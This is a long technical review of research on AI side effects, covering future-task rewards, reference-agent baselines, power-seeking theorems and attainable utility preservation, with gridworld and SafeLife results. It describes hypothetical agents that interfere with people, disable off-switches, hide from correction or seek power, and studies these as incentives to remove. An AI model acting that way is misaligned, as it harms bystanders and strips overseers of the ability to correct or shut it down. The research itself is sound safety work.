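*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) also considers other robots' future tasks. Each robot minimises the cost of its current task plus the expected cost of the next task for every robot in the building. In a simulated restaurant with a cook, a server and a cleaner, this reduced the average cost per task by about 20%, from 377 seconds with ordinary planning to 299 seconds. When each robot anticipated only its own tasks, the average was 321 seconds.

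Their example of a dirty bowl shows how much the cleaner's behavior depends on the prior. The cleaner has to clear a table. If it works alone, it moves the bowl to the nearest counter. If the cook is there too, it washes the bowl and puts it in a cabinet near the stove. With the server added, it leaves the clean bowl on a cart near the server, and when it plans for the full team of three, it leaves the bowl at the sink. The cleaner's task and abilities stay the same throughout, and only the set of possible future tasks changes.

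In another test, the cleaner had no tasks of its own but could spend up to 100 seconds getting things ready after every two tasks by the cook and the server. The average time per task fell from 507 to 263 seconds. This 244-second reduction is much larger than the cleaner's preparation time of at most 50 seconds per task, although part of it may come from having a third robot that can wash dishes.

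All four papers give the robot, at least during training, the correct probabilities of the tasks it will face. The networks learn how much effort those tasks take, but not how likely they are. The results are therefore good evidence that preparation helps when the task distribution $D$ is correct, but they don't show how to obtain $D$. Talukder, Arnob and Stein acknowledge that a robot may meet tasks it has never seen, and Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues suggest learning the distribution during operation and tracking how it changes.

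The obvious way to choose the prior is to count past requests, which works well for common tasks. But if people request a task 1% of the time, a log of 50 requests has a 60% chance of missing it. The designer can reserve some probability for tasks missing from the log, but she then has to list what those tasks might be. If she lists every arrangement of the pieces of a vase as a separate task, the robot will again have a reason to break it.

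## When keeping options open becomes interference

An agent that values its options has a reason to prepare for future tasks, like the robot that washes a bowl before anyone needs it, but it also has a reason to stop people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues test for this in a small model of a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The robot's only task is to get to a spot elsewhere in the room. But once the customer has eaten the dish, the robot can't complete any future task that involves it, so a robot that is also rewarded for being able to do future tasks makes a detour to take the dish off the belt.

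Future-task value depends only on the state of the world, not on how the world got there. It falls by the same amount whether the robot breaks a vase or a guest does. An agent that maximises it therefore has an incentive to prevent other people's irreversible actions.

### The future-task reward

Krakovna and colleagues add an auxiliary reward to the reward for the current task. In a state $s$ before the task ends, it is

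$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, so $F$ corresponds to the prior $D$. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that task's goal from $s$, and the task's term in the sum is 0 if the agent can't reach it. As before, $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks, and the factor $1-\gamma$ becomes 1 when the current task ends. The sum is the future-task value of $s$ for tasks that give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and then end.

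An auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks achievable can give an agent an incentive to interfere, which means departing from a baseline policy for a reason other than the current task. The baseline is a default course of action, such as doing nothing. With that baseline, a robot with no task should do nothing. The test for an interference incentive is to set the current task's reward to zero, so that only the auxiliary reward is left. The incentive exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline from the starting state.

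Their smallest example has two states. In the restaurant, these could be $x_0$, where the sushi is uneaten, and $x_1$, where the customer has eaten it. From $x_0$, the robot can let the dish pass, which leads permanently to $x_1$, or hold it back and stay in $x_0$. Under the baseline, the robot lets it pass. Future task 0 requires uneaten sushi, and future task 1 requires that the customer has eaten.

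From $x_0$, the robot can complete task 0 at once and task 1 in one step. From $x_1$, it can complete only task 1. Leaving out the common factor $\beta(1-\gamma)$, each step in $x_0$ earns $F(0) + \gamma F(1)$ and each step in $x_1$ earns $F(1)$. Holding the dish back is therefore better when

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, this is true whenever task 0 has a probability above about 5%, and a uniform prior gives it 50%. Holding the dish back delays task 1 by only one step, but letting it pass makes task 0 impossible. The robot lets the customer eat only if it is nearly certain that nobody will want the sushi for anything else.

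### A reference agent that does nothing

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent. After $T$ steps the robot is in some state $s_T$, while the reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy from the same start, is in $s'_T$. Both then attempt the future task. The robot gets the reward only when both have reached the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the robot needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, and nothing in the world is random, the future task is worth

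$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\big).$$

A future task counts only to the extent that both agents can achieve it. In the restaurant, the reference agent has let the customer eat and can never complete task 0, so the robot gains nothing from being able to complete it. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equally likely tasks, holding the dish back now earns 0.475 per step instead of 0.975, while letting it pass still earns 0.5.

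The same argument works in any deterministic world. The smaller of the two values cannot exceed the reference agent's value, $\gamma^{n'}$. A robot that follows the baseline is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets $\gamma^{n'}$ for every task at every step. No policy can beat that, so doing nothing is optimal when there is no current task. The robot still has a reason not to break a vase, because the reference agent's vase is whole and breaking its own would make the robot's value the smaller one.

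The cap also removes the reward for useful preparation. Suppose a driver's baseline is to stay parked, ten minutes from the station. If the driver moves to a spot two minutes from the station, the reference agent still needs ten minutes to get there, so a trip from the station is worth no more than before. Trips that start near the old parking place are worth less. A driver with a reference agent therefore stays put, while the driver in the delayed specification game moves towards likely customers.

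The argument fails when the world is random. Suppose a visitor walks in with probability 0.1 and breaks a vase, and ignore discounting. The algorithm simulates the robot's world and the reference agent's world separately. If the robot does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the robot blocks the door, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9, so the robot gains by interfering. The incentive would disappear if the visitor came in both worlds or in neither, since the probability would then be 0.9 whatever the robot did. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference by fixing the random events first. That is easy in a simulator, which can reuse its random numbers, but they don't know how to do it anywhere else.

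The definition also covers only robots without a task. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, pointed out in an interview with Krakovna that it specifies which policy should come first when there is no task reward, but not how to rank the others. That ranking matters once a task makes the robot depart from the baseline. Krakovna agreed that the definition needs more work.

### Results in small worlds

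Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in Sushi and four other gridworlds: Vase, where a vase stands on the shortest path; the Box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*; and two versions of Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins with the same number of boxes in its way, and it can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can never retrieve them.

The experiments compared agents with no auxiliary reward, agents with a reward for being able to return to the starting state ("reversibility"), and agents with the future-task reward. Some agents calculated the future-task reward exactly, while others estimated it with a small neural network. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode at the end of training.

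| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

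The reversibility agent does badly in Box and Soko-coin because, as with the omelette, the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. The agent ends up on the other side of the box whichever way it pushes, and collected coins never come back. It scores well in Sushi for the same reason. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state and has no reason to touch the dish. Krakovna called this an artefact of the test world, and the good score is not evidence that reversibility avoids interference in general.

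The exact agents behave as the theory predicts, which mostly confirms that the worlds test what they were built to test. The agents with a network are more informative, because the exact method ran out of memory with only three boxes. Adding the reference agent reduces the network agents' interference from 64% of episodes to 5%. With three boxes, the network agents still cause about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward. The reference agent makes no difference to side effects, presumably because nothing in the four worlds used to measure them moves unless the agent moves it.

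### Which default to compare with

The reference agent does nothing from the start of the episode. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and an earlier method of Krakovna's instead compare each action with doing nothing for one step from the agent's current state.

On its own, a step-by-step baseline misses delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Researchers usually deal with this by simulating the future and comparing what happens if the robot acts and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing at all. This comparison penalises the robot when it lets go of the vase.

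Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a door to show that this isn't enough. A robot has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it should close the door behind it. When the robot opens the door, the simulation predicts a broken vase and the robot incurs a penalty, whether or not it later closes the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open adds no penalty and closing it takes an extra step, so the robot leaves it open. (AUP, which penalises any change in ability, would even penalise the robot for closing the door.) A baseline that runs from the start instead compares the outcome with a world where the robot never left the house and the vase is whole, so the robot can avoid the penalty only by closing the door.

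A baseline that assumes the robot did nothing from the start can make the robot undo its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the robot gets a reward for taking it off. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Once the robot has its reward, it gains slightly by putting the vase back on the belt, because that brings the world closer to the baseline. In Filan's extreme case, an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as the disease would have.

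Krakovna proposes improving the reward for the task. If the robot earns reward at every step while the vase is whole, it has no reason to put the vase back. This seems right for the vase, but a designer would have to list all the lasting consequences she wants. For a cancer cure, these include whatever people do with their extra years. Krakovna wasn't sure how feasible that is.

The baseline world also becomes less relevant over time. After a year of work, the robot compares the world with one in which it did nothing all year, although people would have made other arrangements in that case. Krakovna considered restarting the baseline whenever the robot finishes part of its task, but found this ad hoc.

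In an AXRP interview, Turner defended the step-by-step baseline by arguing that people react to what an agent does. If they dislike an action and would correct the agent or shut it down, a simulation of the future can include that reaction in the penalty. Turner conceded that the method doesn't distinguish such a reaction from the wind blowing through a door. Treating people's reactions as part of the default also lets an agent avoid a penalty by getting a person to do the damage.

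All these methods also require someone to define what doing nothing means. This is easy in a gridworld with a "stay put" action, but harder for a robot that is already carrying a tray, or in a world where every available action closes off some options. Krakovna thought a better kind of baseline might exist, but also that there might be no good answer.

### The exact solution still interferes

Turner and colleagues put a baseline into the exact solution of the delayed specification game as well. Their Proposition 3.3 assumes a constant chance $p$ of an announcement at each step. It states that a prefix policy is optimal if it maximises the following reward with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$:

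$$R^{\mathcal{M}}(s_i) = \bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_D(s^{\varnothing}_i)\big] - V^*_D(s_i)\Big),$$

where $s^{\varnothing}_i$ is the state the baseline policy would have reached at step $i$. This looks like a proxy reward with a penalty for falling behind the baseline, which is roughly the form of the practical methods. The weight on the penalty is the odds that the announcement comes at a given step.

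However, the proposition holds for every baseline policy, however absurd. To prove it, Turner and colleagues start from the reward $R' = (1-p)\bar{R} + p\,V^*_D$ of the ordinary MDP, subtract

$$p \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_D(s^{\varnothing}_i)\big]$$

from the total, and divide by $1-p$. The amount they subtract depends on the baseline policy and the starting state but not on anything the agent does. It lowers every policy's score equally, so it can't change which policy is best.

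The sushi restaurant gives a numerical example. Suppose that with probability 0.3 the true objective gives a reward of 1 per step while the sushi is uneaten, and with probability 0.7 it gives 1 per step once the customer has eaten. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the future-task value is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 19 = 19.3$ while the sushi is uneaten and $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ afterwards. With $p = 0.1$, the weight on the comparison is $\tfrac19$. The table gives the reward per step from step 1 on. Its last two rows are for a robot that, as with a reference agent, is penalised for each objective it can achieve less well than the baseline but gets no credit for the others.

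| | Baseline lets the dish pass | Baseline holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward for holding the dish back | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Exact reward for letting it pass | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Losses only, holding the dish back | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Losses only, letting it pass | 0.70 | 0.03 |

With the exact reward, holding the dish back is better by 0.19 whichever baseline the designer chooses. When only losses relative to the baseline count, the robot does what the baseline does. The baseline prevents interference only because the robot gets no credit for doing better than it, and removing that credit changes the problem the robot is solving.

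In general, the exact solution holds the dish back when

$$D(\text{uneaten}) > \frac{1-\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}\; D(\text{eaten}).$$

As $p$ approaches 1, this becomes the condition from Krakovna and colleagues' two-state example. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the robot takes the sushi if the first objective has a probability above 46% when $p = 0.01$, above 26% when $p = 0.1$, and above 5% when $p$ is close to 1. It interferes more readily when it expects to learn the true objective soon, because the customer then waits less if she was meant to have the dish.

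This is not a mistake within the game. If there is a 30% chance that the sushi should stay uneaten, a short delay to find out is reasonable, just as a waiter may hold a dish for a moment to check who ordered it. But the game has only one human player, and all she does is make an announcement. The customer is part of the world, like the belt, so the customer's wish to eat undisturbed counts only if the reward functions in $D$ include it. A uniform prior over goal states does not include it, but gives plenty of weight to tasks that require uneaten sushi.

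A designer who wants to prevent interference can therefore write respect for other people's choices into $D$, or keep a crude $D$ and cap the robot's reward at what the baseline could achieve. If the designer writes it into $D$, the theorem still holds, but the designer must know a good deal about what people value. Capping the reward requires only a default policy, but the theorem no longer shows that the robot's behaviour is optimal, and the robot no longer has a reason to prepare for future tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution of their game, and that choosing a baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

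### Options and power

Turner and colleagues also warn that letting an agent maximise its own POWER can be unwise. An agent that shares the world with people may resist correction, or may go so far away that nobody can easily reach it. In a comment that Filan read out on AXRP, Krakovna made the related point that an agent with an interference incentive may try to gain control of its environment to keep people from eliminating options. For example, a more capable version of the sushi robot could lock the restaurant instead of taking one dish.

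In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove that such behaviour does not require a reward for keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either be switched off for good or enter a room with two spots where it can settle. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Being switched off is best in two of them, and a spot in the room is best in the other four.

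Their proof uses the symmetry between final states. If being switched off is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with that of a spot in the room makes the room best. Each assignment that favours being switched off can therefore be paired with one that favours the room, so the room is best under at least half of the assignments that favour either. When they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most rearrangements of any given reward function over the states. If the room had 999 spots instead of two, and each state had a different reward, being switched off would be best under only 1 in 1,000 rearrangements.

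They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual score removed. A player about to be eaten by a ghost faces a single final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. But when Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, Turner agreed that the result for long-run average reward would no longer imply a tendency to stay alive. The answer depends on what counts as a separate state, as it did with the pieces of the broken vase.

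Optimal policies don't always seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example with two actions, one leading to a state with POWER $\tfrac34$ and the other to a state with POWER $\tfrac23$. The second action is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because getting an extra option is a detour for an agent that doesn't need it. Turner compares this to someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. An upgrade would add the missing place, but most people would skip it and go straight to where they want to be.

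An agent waiting for its objective can't skip the upgrade as easily, because it doesn't yet know where it will want to be. If it is very patient, has the same proxy reward everywhere and will learn its objective at the next step, it should choose the state with POWER $\tfrac34$. The power-seeking theorem describes what is optimal for most reward functions when the agent already knows its reward. In the delayed specification game, POWER is part of the agent's score, so the agent seeks it whenever the gain outweighs the loss of proxy reward.

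### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that these results give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. That fear rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that money is too, and most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. To support the fear, a theorem would have to show that agents are likely to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues' theorem shows only that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid being shut down. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

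Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements of a reward function. Designers don't assign rewards to states at random, so the count shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. Thorstad answers that this claim needs a separate argument. He also objects that the models use simple reinforcement learning to describe agents supposedly capable of overpowering humanity, and that they leave out any moral understanding, although existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

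In the later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad extends the criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as a proven or measured fact, but only for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, for goals learned under certain assumptions about training, and in small gridworlds. It also cites Turner's own argument that reward is not what trained policies optimise.

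These objections are strong against predictions about AI systems in general. The objection about designers is much weaker against an agent built to maximise future-task value, because its designer deliberately built in the incentive. How far such an agent would go is still an open question, and depends on its prior and its surroundings. An agent whose prior contains only restaurant orders gains little from controlling the street outside, but one with a uniform prior over every state it can distinguish may gain a lot.

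### Whose options?

Future-task value measures what the agent can achieve, but a broken vase harms the person who wanted to use it. Filan asked Turner why the methods measure the robot's abilities and not the human's. Turner's first, practical reason was that the designer knows which actions the robot can take, whereas it is hard to write down everything a person can do.

Turner's other reason was that the robot's abilities can stand in for its owner's. If she can still correct the robot and it can still do what she wants, she can get that done by asking. This limits how much she can lose, although the robot's abilities don't perfectly match hers. For example, a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than its owner, which doesn't help her. Filan suggested that the argument works best when the robot is her main way of getting things done and accepts her corrections, and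 Turner agreed. In the delayed specification game, this holds by assumption because the agent always adopts the announced objective.

The argument doesn't help the sushi customer. She doesn't give the robot its instructions, so the options it preserves by taking her lunch are not hers. Turner thought the robot would stop the sushi from reaching her even if its policy were only to maintain its power, not maximise it.

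An agent's gain in power isn't always someone else's loss. Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, where a player's power is the most they could get given how the others play. Two bad chess players each have the power to beat the other, so their combined power exceeds the total. The excess shrinks as they improve, and it disappears when each is playing as well as possible against the other. Skilled players in such games can therefore gain power only at each other's expense. Turner had no formal result for games in which everyone can gain, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* does not establish when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others.

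Some researchers have instead built assistants that preserve or increase the human's options. They usually measure these by empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to maximise the human's empowerment without working out what she wants. The method needs no prior over objectives, and it is designed to benefit the human. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

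Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can stay the same when an agent replaces one option with another, so a person could lose a vase she cares about and gain something useless without the score changing. Measuring the human's options also doesn't remove the incentive to interfere. A customer with sushi in front of her can eat it or leave it, but once she eats it she has neither option. An assistant that only maximised her options would therefore have a reason to dissuade her from eating.

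## Attainable utility preservation and what its tests show

An assistant that maximises options, whether its own or a person's, has a reason to interfere. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises an agent for increasing or decreasing what it is able to do. The designer supplies a reward for the task and some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and doesn't need to know the prior over objectives $D$.

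### The reward, term by term

AUP measures an agent's abilities with Q-values. The optimal Q-value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect under $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does as well as it can. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing and $R_1, \dots, R_N$ the auxiliary goals. In the version that Turner and colleagues compare with their theorem, the agent's reward is

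$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_{\text{env}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big| Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \Big|.$$

$R_{\text{env}}$ is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The table compares this with the exact solution of the delayed specification game with a constant chance $p$ of an announcement.

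| | Exact solution | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before the announcement | Average over $D$ | Whatever the designer wrote |
| Objectives whose value counts | All those in $D$, weighted by probability | A finite set, weighted equally |
| Changes in ability | Gains offset losses | Gains and losses both cost |
| Baseline | Any, since it doesn't affect the best policy | Doing nothing for one step from the current state |
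| When a lasting loss counts | At every step until the announcement | Once, when the agent causes it |
| Weight | $p/(1-p)$ | $\lambda$, set by hand |
| Discount factor | $(1-p)\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

Suppose that pushing a box into the next room lowers the value of one auxiliary goal from 12 to 10 and raises that of another from 10 to 12. If these two goals were the whole prior, the robot's future-task value would not change, and the exact solution would neither reward nor penalize the push. AUP penalizes it by $2\lambda$. AUP also penalizes the Uber driver for moving closer to likely customers, so it discourages preparation that the exact solution rewards.

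Attainable utility preservation (AUP), introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Penalising gains is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch a robot off to correct it, and the robot hides. It can then achieve more than it could while switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero, whereas a penalty on any change discourages hiding. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, considers it a bonus that AUP also gives an agent a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

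### How close AUP comes to a solution

As of 2022, nobody had derived AUP as a solution to the delayed specification game. Turner and colleagues encouraged others to find conditions under which AUP solves the game, but nobody appears to have published such a proof since.

A simplified version does come close. Suppose the world stays as it is whenever the agent does nothing, and replace the absolute change with the signed one, so that the agent gains when its average ability rises and pays when it falls. Write $\bar{V}(s)$ for the average optimal value of the auxiliary goals in state $s$. The extra reward at step $i$ is then $\lambda\gamma\,(\bar{V}(s_{i+1}) - \bar{V}(s_i))$. Adding this up over an endless run, with the usual discount, gives

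$$\lambda(1-\gamma) \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \bar{V}(s_i) \;-\; \lambda\gamma\, \bar{V}(s_0).$$

Because the agent can't affect the last term, it behaves as if its reward in each state were $R_{\text{env}} + \lambda(1-\gamma)\bar{V}$. This has the same form as the exact solution's $\bar{R} + \tfrac{p}{1-p}V^*_D$, but the discount factors differ.

The argument fails for AUP itself. Ordinary movement brings an agent nearer to some goals and takes it farther from others, and AUP penalizes both changes because its penalty uses absolute values. The argument also fails if the world changes on its own, since doing nothing then has effects too.

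### Five small worlds

*Conservative Agency* tests AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect or bad incentive to avoid:

- Options: pushing a box into a corner on the way to a goal.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch. An agent that leaves the switch alone shuts down before it reaches the goal, and this is the best result.
- Offset: taking a vase off a conveyor belt for a reward and then putting it back.
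- Interference: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The comparison includes relative reachability, an earlier method of Krakovna's. It penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. If $\rho(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$, and $s'$ is the baseline state, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(\rho(s';x) - \rho(s;x),\; 0\big).$$

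This amounts to using one auxiliary goal per state and counting only losses. It requires computing how reachable each state is from every state, or 10,000 pairs in a world with 100 states. AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
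| AUP, baseline of never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agents with both planning and a penalty simulated nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. Correction shows why simulating several steps matters. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of 1. A longer simulation includes the shutdown that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, so disabling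 the switch receives a larger penalty.

The auxiliary goals in these tests were random and contained no information about boxes or people, yet five of them were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. *Conservative Agency* takes this as evidence that the values of very different goals tend to rise and fall together. It also predicts that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value. If so, AUP's better results would be due to those design choices rather than the random goals.

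### Grading an agent by what it can do later

The theorem can be used to grade any agent, including one not built to solve the game. Turner and colleagues let an agent follow its own policy for ten steps, then revealed a true objective $R$ and assumed optimal behaviour from there. The agent's delayed specification score is its total discounted reward under $R$, before and after the announcement, averaged over the true objectives being tested. They used Options and Damage to compare AUP with a plain agent that maximised only the task reward. The discount factor was 0.996, the penalty weight was 0.01, and AUP used 20 random auxiliary goals. Neither agent had access to the objectives used to score it.

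One test used 1,000 random objectives, which gave each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Another used the intended objective, which gave 1 per step at the goal and subtracted 2 for the side effect. A third reversed the sign of the intended objective, so it rewarded the side effect and penalized being at the goal. The table shows AUP's score minus the plain agent's.

| True objective | Options | Damage |
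|---|---|---|
| Random: share of draws in which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended | 472 | 495 |
| Negation of the intended | −2 | −20 |

With this discount factor, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. The mean gain on random objectives is therefore about 6% of the largest possible value in Options and 0.5% in Damage. A permanent penalty of 2 per step totals 500, so AUP's gains of 472 and 495 on the intended objective are nearly the whole penalty for the side effect. On the negated objective, AUP loses little because the agent can cause the side effect as soon as it learns that the objective rewards it, and a delay of ten steps at 2 per step loses about 20.

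The last two rows together give a cleaner test of the theorem. Suppose the intended objective and its negation are equally likely, as with the owner who wants her vase either whole or in pieces. The proxy reward is then 0 in every state, and the rewards from the first ten steps cancel, leaving only the difference in future-task value. This is $(472-2)/2 = 235$ in Options and $(495-20)/2 = 237.5$ in Damage. Being able to choose whether to cause the side effect saves 500 in one of the two cases, or 250 on average, and discounting over ten steps reduces this to 240. AUP therefore keeps almost all of that value, while the plain agent loses it.

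Turner and colleagues don't know why the random objectives gave such a different result in Damage. One possible reason is that these objectives assign a separate reward to each position of the pacing person. While the person is there, the agent can't stay in a single best state, so removing the person may create about as much value as it destroys. Random objectives don't systematically count an injury as a loss, much as a uniform prior over states doesn't favour a whole vase over its pieces.

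### What so small a test can show

The scores match common sense about which agent behaved better in each world, at least under the intended objective. This was the purpose of the experiment, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AUP to pass these cases. The 1,000 sampled objectives were tested only in these two worlds, so the results don't show how AUP would do in others. The objectives were also drawn from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary goals.

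Options and Damage are the two worlds that every version of AUP had already passed in 2019, so they can't help a designer choose between versions. Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty without the absolute value, which produced the same policies. As written, their formula for this variant subtracts the signed change, so it penalizes the agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability, the opposite of what the exact solution does. If even this reversal left the behaviour unchanged, the matching policies are no evidence that the sign is unimportant elsewhere.

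The experiment also doesn't include an agent that follows the theorem's optimal policy. A computer could find that policy by working backwards from step 10, because there are only dozens of states and the revelation time is known. Comparing AUP with that agent would have shown how much AUP loses by being a cruder method. The published comparison shows only that AUP usually does better than an agent that ignores the problem.

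### Reading the weight as a chance of correction

One could read AUP's weight as the odds of an announcement, like the $p/(1-p)$ in the exact solution, and ask how soon an AUP agent behaves as if it expected to be corrected.

In the 2022 experiment, the agent could stay at the goal and collect reward at every step, so Turner and colleagues multiplied the task reward by $1-\gamma = 0.004$ to keep it from outweighing the penalty. The penalty weight relative to the task reward was therefore $0.01/0.004 = 2.5$. Setting $p/(1-p) = 2.5$ gives $p \approx 0.71$, or a mean wait of 1.4 steps.

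This conversion ignores that AUP penalizes a lasting loss only once, while the exact solution counts it at every step of the wait. In the simplified version of AUP above, a weight of 2.5 on changes is equivalent to a weight of $2.5 \times 0.004 = 0.01$ on the level of ability at each step. Then $p$ is also about 0.01, and the mean wait is about 100 steps. Both conversions assume that the auxiliary goals stand in for $D$ and that the absolute value makes no difference, and neither corrects for the different discount factors. The actual wait was ten steps, which is between the two estimates. The weight is best seen as a setting that worked, not as a belief about when the correction would come.

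### SafeLife

The largest test of AUP, from 2020, uses a set of game worlds called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced these worlds to grade agents on both reward and side effects. They follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can upset a pattern just by approaching it. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

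In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tasked agents with either building patterns of grey cells ("append") or removing red ones ("prune"). The task reward does not depend on green cells. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to it.

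Random goals over whole images would have been too hard to learn, so AUP used a single learned auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of a plain agent that used the same learning algorithm. The last task adds "spawners", which create new cells at random.

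| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of the plain agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Append, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Prune | About the same | About 75% |
| Append, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

AUP sometimes learned faster. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that its penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. That may be true of optimal policies, but these agents were still learning. A simpler agent that was penalised for every changed cell often caused fewer side effects than AUP, but it earned less reward, and on tasks with spawners it usually earned none.

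The agents were trained and tested in the same eight worlds, so the results overstate how well all of them would do in new ones. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, with a new world in every episode, AUP reduced the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.93, but reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. Compressing each image into 16 numbers instead of one restored the reward to 32.0 with about the same side effects. Even in eight fixed worlds, AUP's side effects in this set of runs were 52% of the plain agent's, compared with 28% in the other set.

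The same runs show how much depends on the penalty weight.

| Final $\lambda$ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
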